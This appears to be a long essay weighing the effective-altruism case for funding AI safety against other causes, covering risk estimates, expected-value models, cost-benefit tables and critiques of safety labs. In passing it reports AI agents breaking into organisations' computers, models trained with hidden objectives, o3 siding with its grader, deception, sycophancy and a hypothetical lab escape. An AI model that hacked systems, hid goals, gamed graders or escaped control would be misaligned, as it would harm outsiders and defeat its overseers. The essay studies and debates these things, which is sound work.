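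Matthews also explained his mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. Trötzmüller's interviewees and many respondents to the EA Survey reasoned similarly. But these groups turned out to be worse at predicting the future than Matthews had thought, or less interested in trying. He had also distrusted any argument that required much imagination about the future.

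Matthews now trusts the people who predicted powerful AI "much, much more". He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, though they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, and Olah and Askell work for Anthropic, so none of them is a neutral judge of whether AI matters, but anyone can check the forecasts.

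Matthews's retraction is narrow. He says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would soon become hugely important, but he does not say he should have adopted any particular estimate of the danger. He points out that the people he now trusts disagree widely, and he remains very sceptical of some of their predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, some of whose predictions went badly wrong. AI's progress also does not answer his other argument from 2015, that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes are a poor basis for choosing a cause.

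We can use Carlsmith's table to estimate roughly how much the community's record should change our minds. The community has been right about AI's abilities, and largely right that companies would want AI that plans and acts. If we therefore raise his first two premises to 100% and leave the other four alone, his original estimate doubles from 5% to 10%. But most of the gap between 10% and Soares's 77% comes from the premises about alignment, damage and loss of control, and success in forecasting test scores or revenue is little evidence about those.

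The record would count for more if it showed that the community generally has good judgement. One possible link Carlsmith considered between his premises was that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". If so, success on the early premises should raise our confidence in all the later ones. But apart from that, Carlsmith could see no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives. And the community's members can't all be right about the later premises, since people with similar forecasts of AI's progress put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from a few per cent to more than 90%.

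Checking what they predicted about AI going wrong would be more informative. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith gave a scale of possible warnings, from an AI that escapes from a lab and steals cryptocurrency to one that kills people. He guessed that people would see the problem coming and carry on anyway. The 2026 break-ins belong at the mild end of his scale, and companies have kept building more capable agents since. Events so far fit his guess, but they also fit Garfinkel's expectation that small failures would come first and give people time to learn.

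Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers by 2030. They cover alignment research and harmful power-seeking as well as AI's abilities, so they should be a better test of the community's judgement than its forecasts of progress have been. The institute leaves open how far to trust a group's views about 2100 if it proves right about 2030.

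## If the risk is real, should it come before other causes?

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, as the worried experts in the 2023 study thought. A donor with $1,000 could buy only a small reduction in that risk, and the same money would buy mosquito nets for a few hundred people. Some sceptics therefore think other causes should come first even when they accept high estimates of the risk, at least for the sake of argument.

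### Matthews and the wizard

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees mentioned Pascal's mugging. In Yudkowsky's original version of this thought experiment, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If you think there is any chance he is telling the truth, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

Matthews thought he had heard the same reasoning at the 2015 conference. In his Vox article about the conference, he wrote that people told him even a minuscule chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Bostrom had reached that figure by assuming that humanity would travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers. Matthews replied with an example, later quoted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours*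 (2021). A wizard says that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a magic spell. Even if the chance he is right is far below one in a quadrillion, paying him saves more than 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

Matthews also complained that the probabilities were made up. For all anyone knew, a $1,000 gift to MIRI might cut the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the gift would be excellent at the first figure and worthless at the second.

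The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when, in the same second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The researcher also turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row, and a newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance assumed for the donation helping.

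Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, argued that the case for AI safety does not depend on tiny probabilities. AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050, and Matthews had given no reason to put the chance that safety work would be useful below one in a hundred. Carey also quoted a comparison by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours with volunteering on a US presidential campaign, which nobody calls a Pascal's mugging even though a volunteer's chance of swinging the result is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

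These replies address the wizard case. Advocates mostly put the risk itself at several per cent or more, and people often take small chances of large benefits. But a donor also needs to know how much one donation or one career changes the risk.

For example, if the risk is 20%, AI safety organisations might together lower it by one percentage point or by only a thousandth of one. These organisations had about 1,100 staff in 2025. If they lower the risk by one percentage point and each staff member contributes equally, each lowers it by about 1 in 110,000, close to the top of Wiblin's range, and in expectation saves about 73,000 of the eight billion people now alive. If they lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each saves about 73 people in expectation. A donor could save as many by giving $365,000 to a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

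A sceptic can't avoid this by ignoring every probability below some threshold. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the movement's forum, points out that a 1 in 100 risk per century is the same as a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so whether it falls below the threshold would depend on how someone described it. Similarly, anyone can divide a large reduction in risk into thousands of tiny contributions, and it would be odd if none of them counted.

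### Why high risk might make prevention less valuable

Thorstad's objection concerns the future lives that make the stakes look so large. He told Pierson and Gibert on their podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that he had never belonged to the movement, though he spent his years at Oxford in a building full of effective altruists and admired their work on poverty and health.

Longtermists often believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that the first belief undermines the second. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably doesn't have a long future to save.

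He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.51v and so on, which add up to 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one.

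Now suppose that people halve this century's risk but can't affect later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 90%. People reach later centuries only if they survive this one, so the value of the whole future rises by an eighth, from 4v to 4.5v. Halving the risk is therefore worth 0.5v, or half a century of human life. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, so even removing it completely is worth only v, the value of one century.

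That result does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 2% risk to 1% would raise the value of the future from 49v to 49.5v, again a gain of 0.5v. A safer world has a more valuable future, but halving its risk makes less difference to the chance of reaching that future, and the two effects cancel. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, however, is worth 0.05v where the risk is 20% and 0.5v where it is 2%. By this measure, pessimists have less reason than optimists to value the same reduction.

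Half a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, since it includes the lives of billions of people. Thorstad disputes the claim that even a minuscule reduction in risk should come before every other cause. On this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Some changes to the model strengthen the longtermist case, but not by much while the risk stays at 20% per century. If the value of each century grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v), halving this century's risk is worth 2.5v. If it grows quadratically (v, 4v, 9v), halving this century's risk is worth 22.5v. In the original model, halving the risk in every century is worth 5v. But with quadratic growth and a risk of only 0.2%, halving this century's risk is worth about 250,000v.

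In a related paper of the same year, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argued that longtermists' calculations often ignore background risk. A project that prevents one catastrophe saves less of the future if another is likely to follow.

### Could the danger be temporary?

Longtermists can escape this argument by saying that the risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", in which a civilisation invents technologies that could destroy it and either learns to control them or dies.

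Thorstad illustrates why the length of this period matters. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive, should try hard to survive. If they face the same daily risk for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

The table applies his formula to halving this century's risk, with a risk of 20% per century until the perils end.

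| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

So the escape works only if the perilous period is short and the risk then becomes very low. In the best case in the table, the risk falls 2,000-fold within two centuries. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a drop like this and finds each too weak.

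One reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by learning to act together. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people. Uniting everyone would give either country less than seven times as many people to protect, which is a much smaller change than a 2,000-fold drop in risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Rich countries eventually clean up their pollution for much the same reason. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while people who worry about AI and engineered diseases think it comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that could push an asteroid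 away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

The last idea is to settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of all life on Earth would "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

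But he sets aside the reason most relevant to AI safety, that AI itself could end the perils, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. Several readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, his forum post about the argument, thought this was the main reason. One commenter suggested that the danger from AI comes only once, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe people out, any later rogue AI will face an opponent at least as capable that had a head start. Another expected aligned AI to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A third was less sure, because such an AI would have to keep to human values for millions of years and get along with AIs in distant colonies.

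Other commenters disputed the assumption of constant risk. If humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk of extinction in each was probably lower than the assumed 10%, because surviving that many centuries at 10% would take a lot of luck. The 80th century will therefore probably be safer too. One commenter compared the mistake to giving a sports team a 30% chance of winning every game without considering that the team might be better than expected.

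A time of perils can also matter even if we think it unlikely. Suppose you give the best case in the table a 1% chance and think the risk will otherwise stay at 20% forever. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 8.5v, and 8v of that comes from the 1%. Thorstad agreed that if the future could be valuable enough, even a one in a million chance might make the reduction astronomically valuable. But he said nobody should assume even that chance without an argument, because few quantities in nature rise suddenly, drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. A commenter thought such low probabilities were badly miscalibrated and offered him a bet, at 2,000 to 1, that within ten years he would think the time of perils more likely than not.

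Thorstad also said that he wasn't trying to refute longtermism with a single argument. If the best long-term project looks 10¹⁵ times better than the best short-term one, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils reduces that advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the moral theory might reduce it another tenfold, and so might doubts about whether the future will be good.

Thorstad's argument works well against someone who expects the risk to stay high for many centuries, but much less well against the many advocates who expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it safe within a century or two. To answer them, he has to rely on his separate doubts about whether AI will become that powerful. An advocate could instead give the time of perils only a one in a million chance and multiply that by 10⁵² lives, but this faces the objection Matthews makes with his wizard example, that such reasoning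 could justify almost anything.

### The case from present lives

Advocates can avoid most of this dispute by leaving future generations out of the argument. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, do this by using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety. They also think governments can't adopt longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

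They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates of 5%, 3% and 10% respectively imply a combined risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

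Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The measures include vaccine research, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance.

1. The measures cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so this saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
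3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the benefits to everyone else are ignored. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. Their best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate and less cautious values for the other figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

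This case doesn't depend on a vast future or a time of perils. It is also far from Pascal's mugging, since governments regularly pay to reduce risks of this size. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough that its benefits to people alive today justify it, and says his argument does little to challenge such work.

The argument still depends on the size of the risk and on whether the measures work. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point cut mainly by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. AI is also a small part of the package, accounting for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. The package might therefore pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI alone would be worthwhile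 if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

Effective altruists have a much harder test, because they want the best use of money, not just a good one. Cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million people worldwide in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. At either price, the spending is well worth it for a government that will pay $7 million to save a life, but not for a donor who can save one for $5,000.

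### Malaria nets or AI safety?

If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, an extra $1 billion spent on them saves 200,000 lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and every life counts equally, the same money spent on AI safety has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40,000 to match that.

The table shows how many lives of people alive today the $1 billion would save in expectation, depending on how high the risk is and what share of it the money removes. The three risk levels are the sceptics' final median estimate in the 2023 study, Carlsmith's original estimate, and the worried experts' final median estimate.

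| Risk of catastrophe | Money removes 0.001% of the risk | Money removes 0.1% | Money removes 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12% | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 20% | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 16 million |

In the first column, nets are the better choice at every level of risk. In the second, AI safety is better if the risk is 5% or 20%. For AI safety to be the better choice, the money would have to remove about 2% of the risk if the sceptics are right, but only about 0.0125% if the worried experts are.

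The answer depends most on what share of the risk extra money would remove. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 170, but the share could easily vary by more. It could even be negative, if the work does harm, and no trial can measure it.

Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers is strongest here. He was wrong to choose 10⁻⁶⁶, but a $1,000 gift has to lower the risk by about 1 in 40 billion to match the same gift spent on bed nets, and nobody can say whether the actual reduction is ten times larger or ten times smaller than that.

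The other assumptions matter less, except those about the future. Nets mostly save young children, who lose more years by dying than the average person, so counting years instead of lives might raise the bar for AI safety by half. Some advocates reply that nets are worth little if AI is about to kill everyone, but a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the value of nets by at most 20%. A short time of perils, however, can multiply the value of AI safety by hundreds, enough to reverse many of the results in the table.

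AI safety is also less neglected than it used to be, which weakens the case for putting it first. Coefficient Giving expects to spend roughly three times as much on the field in 2026 as it did in 2025. By the formula effective altruists use to compare causes, an extra dollar now does about a third as much good as it did, unless the problem has grown or become easier to work on. Advocates can say it has grown, because powerful AI looks closer. Money for bed nets has diminishing returns too, and if AI company shareholders start giving away tens of billions of dollars a year, neither cause will be able to use all of it as cost-effectively as it uses money today.

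### Donors who dislike long shots

All these calculations treat a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people as equal to saving one person for certain. Many donors don't feel that way. Some would rather be confident that their money did something, and a few philosophers think this can be reasonable.

One way to model such a donor is to square the probability of success before multiplying it by the number of lives saved. In the earlier choice between a charity that certainly saves 200 people and a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million, squaring turns the project's chance into one in a million. That cuts its value from 1,000 lives to one, so the charity is far better for this donor.

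A different kind of caution favours AI safety. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, whether or not their own money makes the difference, should give extra weight to extinction. But people who distrust probabilities that nobody can measure will prefer bed nets, even if they don't mind long shots with known odds, such as a lottery.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared causes under several attitudes to risk. It found that campaigns to free hens from cages did well under almost all of them, while the ranking of work on existential risk depended heavily on which attitude a donor took. So whether caution favours work on existential risk depends on what the donor is being cautious about.

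A single donor's wish to be certain of making a difference is understandable, but donors who all act on it can help fewer people, on average, than if they thought as a group. Suppose 1,000 donors each turn down a separate long shot like the one above and choose the safe charity. Together they save 200,000 people. If they had all taken the long shots, they would have saved a million in expectation, with about a 63% chance that at least one project succeeded.

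### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well, because AGI might arrive by 2030 and it thought most of the best career opportunities now involved that transition. It had considered AI a top priority for years but had also helped people find work on other problems, and it kept its existing advice on those problems online.

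Some members objected, including people who worked on AI. They argued that it was too uncertain which cause was best for one of the movement's central organisations to commit to just one. Many people had also discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, and members feared that newcomers who cared about poverty or animals would now find nothing there for them.

The case for the change is strongest if timelines are short, but short timelines also limit what people can achieve in new careers. Someone who read the announcement and spent three years retraining would have had about two years to work before 2030. That favours people who already have useful skills over students, who have long been a large part of 80,000 Hours' audience. Also, if AI safety organisations can't hire everyone who applies, the next applicant adds much less than the average employee does, and might do more good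 in a less crowded field.

At least one critic has since changed their mind. In a discussion of Matthews's 2026 retraction, a former researcher at Giving What We Can said they had opposed 80,000 Hours being explicitly longtermist and had worried about the 2025 shift. They now thought they had got a lot of that wrong, given how fast AI was developing and how much remained to be done. Another participant also admitted badly underestimating AI, but still suspected that the movement would have done more good by keeping to work on malaria nets and caged hens, because they had seen no strong evidence that its work on AI had made the technology safer.

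## Does AI safety work reduce the risk?

The comparison with malaria nets depended on what share of the risk an extra billion dollars would remove. Some sceptics think the share is close to zero. They argue that companies would do most of the useful work anyway, because customers want AI that does what they ask. They also argue that small institutes contribute little because they can't study the leading models, and complain that advocates measure success by papers, staff and new institutes instead of by reduced risk. These arguments are about what the work achieves, so even someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely can make them.

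### What can advocates point to?

Matthews (2026) withdrew his 2015 criticism in *The AI people have been right a lot*. One commenter replied that being right about AI's progress was not the same as changing the outcome. The commenter argued that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made people familiar with dangerous AI decades ago, so politicians and religious leaders might be worried by now even without an AI safety movement. MIRI had existed for 25 years and Redwood Research for five, but the commenter could not name a breakthrough by either. The commenter thought a group called Good Ancestors had probably helped persuade the Australian government to consider an AI safety institute, but that the government might have done so without any lobbying, because it talked mostly about deepfake pornography and jobs.

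The commenter admitted to knowing little about the field, so it is only weak evidence against a breakthrough that they couldn't think of one. In reply, a former Giving What We Can researcher listed several achievements: better-staffed government institutes, testing bodies such as METR, training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot, and much policy work. Many of the people doing this work had accepted lower pay to do so.

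Another participant pointed out that this didn't meet the challenge, because everything on the list was an intermediate result. The commenter had questioned whether such results reduce risk and whether they would have happened anyway. The former researcher partly agreed, but said that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

That fairly explains why direct proof is missing. But a list of institutes and training programmes is weak evidence of lower risk, because it would look much the same if they made no one safer. Researchers can still check whether the field's methods work on the failures that models already have, just as a town that has never had a fire can check whether its fire hoses work.

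### Would companies have done the work anyway?

The same commenter thought that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models without any encouragement, because customers don't want a black box. In reply, another participant counted citations of recent papers on this kind of research, called interpretability, and compared the results with a watchdog's safety ratings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else. All these companies have customers, so customer demand alone can't explain the gap. However, the search was rough, and papers are another intermediate result.

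Companies face the most commercial pressure to fix failures that their customers notice. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 harmed people who were not customers. If companies neglect some failures because the harm falls on outsiders, charitable money can make the most difference in preventing those failures.

Safety work can be worth doing early even if companies would eventually do it. Suppose outside researchers develop a reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems in 2028, and companies would not have developed one until 2031. Having the test early could prevent a disaster if dangerous AI arrives in 2029, but would make little difference if it arrives in 2040.

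### Shah's optimism

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, made a more detailed case for relying on ordinary AI researchers. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he estimated a chance of about 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without additional intervention by longtermists.

Like Garfinkel, he expected gradual progress, with problems appearing in weaker systems first. He thought that machine learning researchers would then fix these problems, since nobody wants to build misaligned AI. He was also less worried than most about a race between developers, because going slightly faster would gain a developer a little more power but also slightly raise the risk of extinction, a bad trade even for a selfish developer. Finally, he guessed that AI ten times as intelligent as people would still mostly use concepts that people understand, so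 people could supervise it and it could help to align later systems.

The estimate depends heavily on AI progressing gradually, which Shah thought much more likely than a sudden jump. He called this his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. If AI's abilities did jump suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70%, although he was very unsure what such a world would look like. That is consistent with his 10% estimate only if he thought a sudden jump was at most about 14% likely, because 70% of 14% is about 10%. He thought he and the pessimists probably also disagreed about whether researchers would really solve the problems or just apply patches that fail on more powerful systems.

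Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, argued that a 10% chance of existential catastrophe is still a strong reason to work on AI safety. He estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort by longtermists could halve that loss because so few people were working on the problem. Adam Gleave, another interviewee, doubted the traditional arguments for AI risk but thought the field was not doing the science and engineering needed to make AI reliable, which left room for others to help.

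Robin Hanson was more sceptical. He thought that perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem, and that the rest of the effort should wait until there was a concrete design to work on. Shah agreed with almost all of this, though he remarked that it was more or less an argument that he shouldn't be doing AI safety research at all.

About five months after the interview, Shah still broadly agreed with what he had said. He added that most of his optimism came from two general points: researchers would not ignore the warning signs, and the arguments for AI risk were not conclusive. Christiano has since become much more worried. Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the 2019 interview, he had said that evidence from more powerful systems was most likely to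 change his mind.

Part of Shah's forecast has come true. Weaker systems have misbehaved before stronger ones could do catastrophic damage, and researchers have investigated the misbehaviour. It is less clear that they are solving the underlying problems. Hanson's reason for waiting is much weaker now that researchers have real systems to study.

It is also hard to separate what companies would do anyway from what they do because of the movement. Shah himself went to work for one of them, and Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at the 2015 conference, co-founded another. When a company does safety research because it employs people who worried about AI early on, that research is partly a result of their early concern.

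### Omega's critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023, anonymous authors calling themselves Omega examined two AI safety laboratories in detail. They thought that some of the money spent on AI safety was producing too little, though they were not sceptical of the cause itself.

Omega began with Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021 that had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. One of its first projects was to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting hurt. The project fell well short, and the researchers could still find failures just by sampling the model's output at random. Omega argued that this was predictable, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist deliberate attacks, and the best method known still classified fewer than half of the altered images correctly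 on a standard test.

Omega blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers. It also criticised Redwood for high staff turnover, for leaving much of its research unpublished, and for its close ties to its main funder. One of the funder's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Omega estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a laboratory at Berkeley, but not 3.5 times the output.

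Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, pointed out that about a third of the money paid for Constellation, an office Redwood ran for several organisations. Without that third, Redwood's annual funding was only about twice the Berkeley laboratory's. Thomas agreed that the output was too low and said Redwood's biggest mistake was growing too quickly, which Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about. But he denied that his team had been ignorant of earlier research. He also said most of Redwood's expected value lay in futures where it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

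Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years. If a bold project fails, people can always say afterwards that the failure was obvious. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but should have noticed sooner that its approach wasn't working.

Redwood's later record gives this objection some support. The organisation pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. A defender in the 2026 exchange suspected that this work would not have happened without Redwood. Matthews now calls Redwood "perhaps the most interesting center of technical AI safety work" outside the major companies, although he works for its main funder.

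The second, harsher critique, Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), looked at Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and grown to at least 22 employees in about a year. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's published research combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, and saw no clear plan for what the company would do when profit and safety conflicted. Omega also made accusations about Conjecture's leadership, which outsiders can't check because they rested partly on confidential sources.

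Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, but agreed that its research output had been weak, which it said it had already admitted publicly. It argued that anyone worried about a race to build powerful AI should look at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected to Omega's anonymity, arguing that an organisation should be able to face its accuser, especially when the accuser wants it to stop hiring or lose its funding.

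Both laboratories, then, conceded that their early output was poor, but this doesn't show that funding them was a mistake. If a donor gives ten laboratories $10 million each and one makes a discovery worth far more than $100 million, the donor has done well even if the other nine produce nothing of value. But at least one laboratory has to succeed eventually. Omega also judged the laboratories mainly on the quality and cost of their research, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the research made AI safer.

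### Do small institutes need the leading models?

One interviewee in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* wanted funders to influence the big AI companies instead of paying for small institutes. The same interviewee said that theoretical work at places like MIRI had contributed little apart from popularising the problem.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) shows why access to a model matters. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer can, failed.

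In the 2026 exchange, an advocate cited this result as proof that interpretability tools can detect misalignment. The sceptical commenter thought the set-up was artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. The tools were also not essential, because one team that was not allowed to use the main one succeeded by searching the training data instead.

But outside researchers sometimes get access. Apollo Research's study of how o3 came to side with its grader used versions of the model from different stages of training, which OpenAI had to provide. Redwood needed no special permission to run its own test on gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download that model. So the objection is strong against institutes that work entirely from the outside, but much weaker against those that have agreements with companies or can answer their questions with open models.

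### How neglected is AI safety now?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with about 620 full-time staff. Only about 90 of these staff worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If those figures are roughly right, companies were doing a small part of the work, which counts against the idea that they would do nearly all of it unprompted.

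The figures are rough, though. McAleese estimated staff numbers from organisations' websites, and his list includes one organisation twice. Companies and universities may also employ people who do similar work under another name.

Funding has grown faster than staffing. The table shows what three large funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expected or seemed likely to give in 2026. It combines Coefficient Giving's own figures with those in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

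| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | more than $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | more than $60 million | about $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million |

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the figure for the first half of the year, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate. Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give $100 million in 2026. Together the four funders would give about $1.5 billion, although Manifund warns that some money may be counted under more than one funder.

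Spending on AI safety is still tiny compared with investment in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, about 1,500 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Advocates often make such comparisons, although neglectedness is usually judged by how much funding the field itself already receives. The industry's size matters for a different reason, which is that safety research has more to keep up with if each new generation of AI brings new dangers.

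Skilled people may now be scarcer than money. Staff numbers grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, while these funders' giving roughly tripled in a single year. Unless hiring has sped up just as much, there is more money for each researcher than before. Omega noted in 2023 that the field was short of senior people who could manage a team or develop a research programme. Another experienced researcher may therefore add much more to the field than another donor, and more than another beginner who needs supervision.

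### If AI can do the research

AI could ease that shortage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

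Advocates can cite the agents' measurable progress as evidence that alignment research is tractable. That progress also fits Shah's expectation that AI would help with alignment. Sceptics can reply that a company did the work, and that charities have less reason to pay people for research that AI will soon do better and more cheaply.

The sceptics' reply is convincing for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but somebody first has to discover a failure and find a way to measure it. AI also seems worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. If this lasts, human researchers will make the most difference by finding new kinds of failure and choosing what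 to work on. The human figure is also a warning to funders, because it suggests that even informed people often disagree about which safety research is good.

### What evidence would settle the matter?

Nobody can compare this world with one in which no donor funded AI safety work, but it is possible to get better evidence on each of the sceptics' points.

If customer demand is enough to make AI companies build safe models, companies with few safety staff should produce models about as safe as those of companies with many. An independent tester could check this by comparing models of similar ability, looking especially for failures that users wouldn't notice or that harm other people. If the models did equally well, sceptics would have a strong case. If the companies that take safety more seriously did much better, the next question would be how many of them would have taken it as seriously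 without the movement's ideas, money and recruits.

Advocates could show that small institutes matter by documenting cases in which a company with nothing similar under way adopted a method from outside and then had fewer failures in tests it had not prepared for. A company that delayed a release because an outside tester found a danger its own staff had missed would be even better evidence. A long search that found no such cases would count against the institutes.

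Funders could also run their own experiment by choosing at random when they can't decide between applications, then checking several years later what happened to the people they turned down. If most of them had found other money or done the same research at a company, the grants had little counterfactual impact.

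## Has the AI safety movement made the danger worse?

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts whether their field had made any big mistakes. Adam Gleave told him that the field, judging by its track record, "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

Critics who say the AI safety movement has made the danger worse usually think the risk is high. They argue that the movement's warnings drew founders and money into building AGI, that its research made AI products more useful and so more profitable, and that its ties to AI companies have left it unwilling to oppose them.

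### Did the warnings help to start the race?

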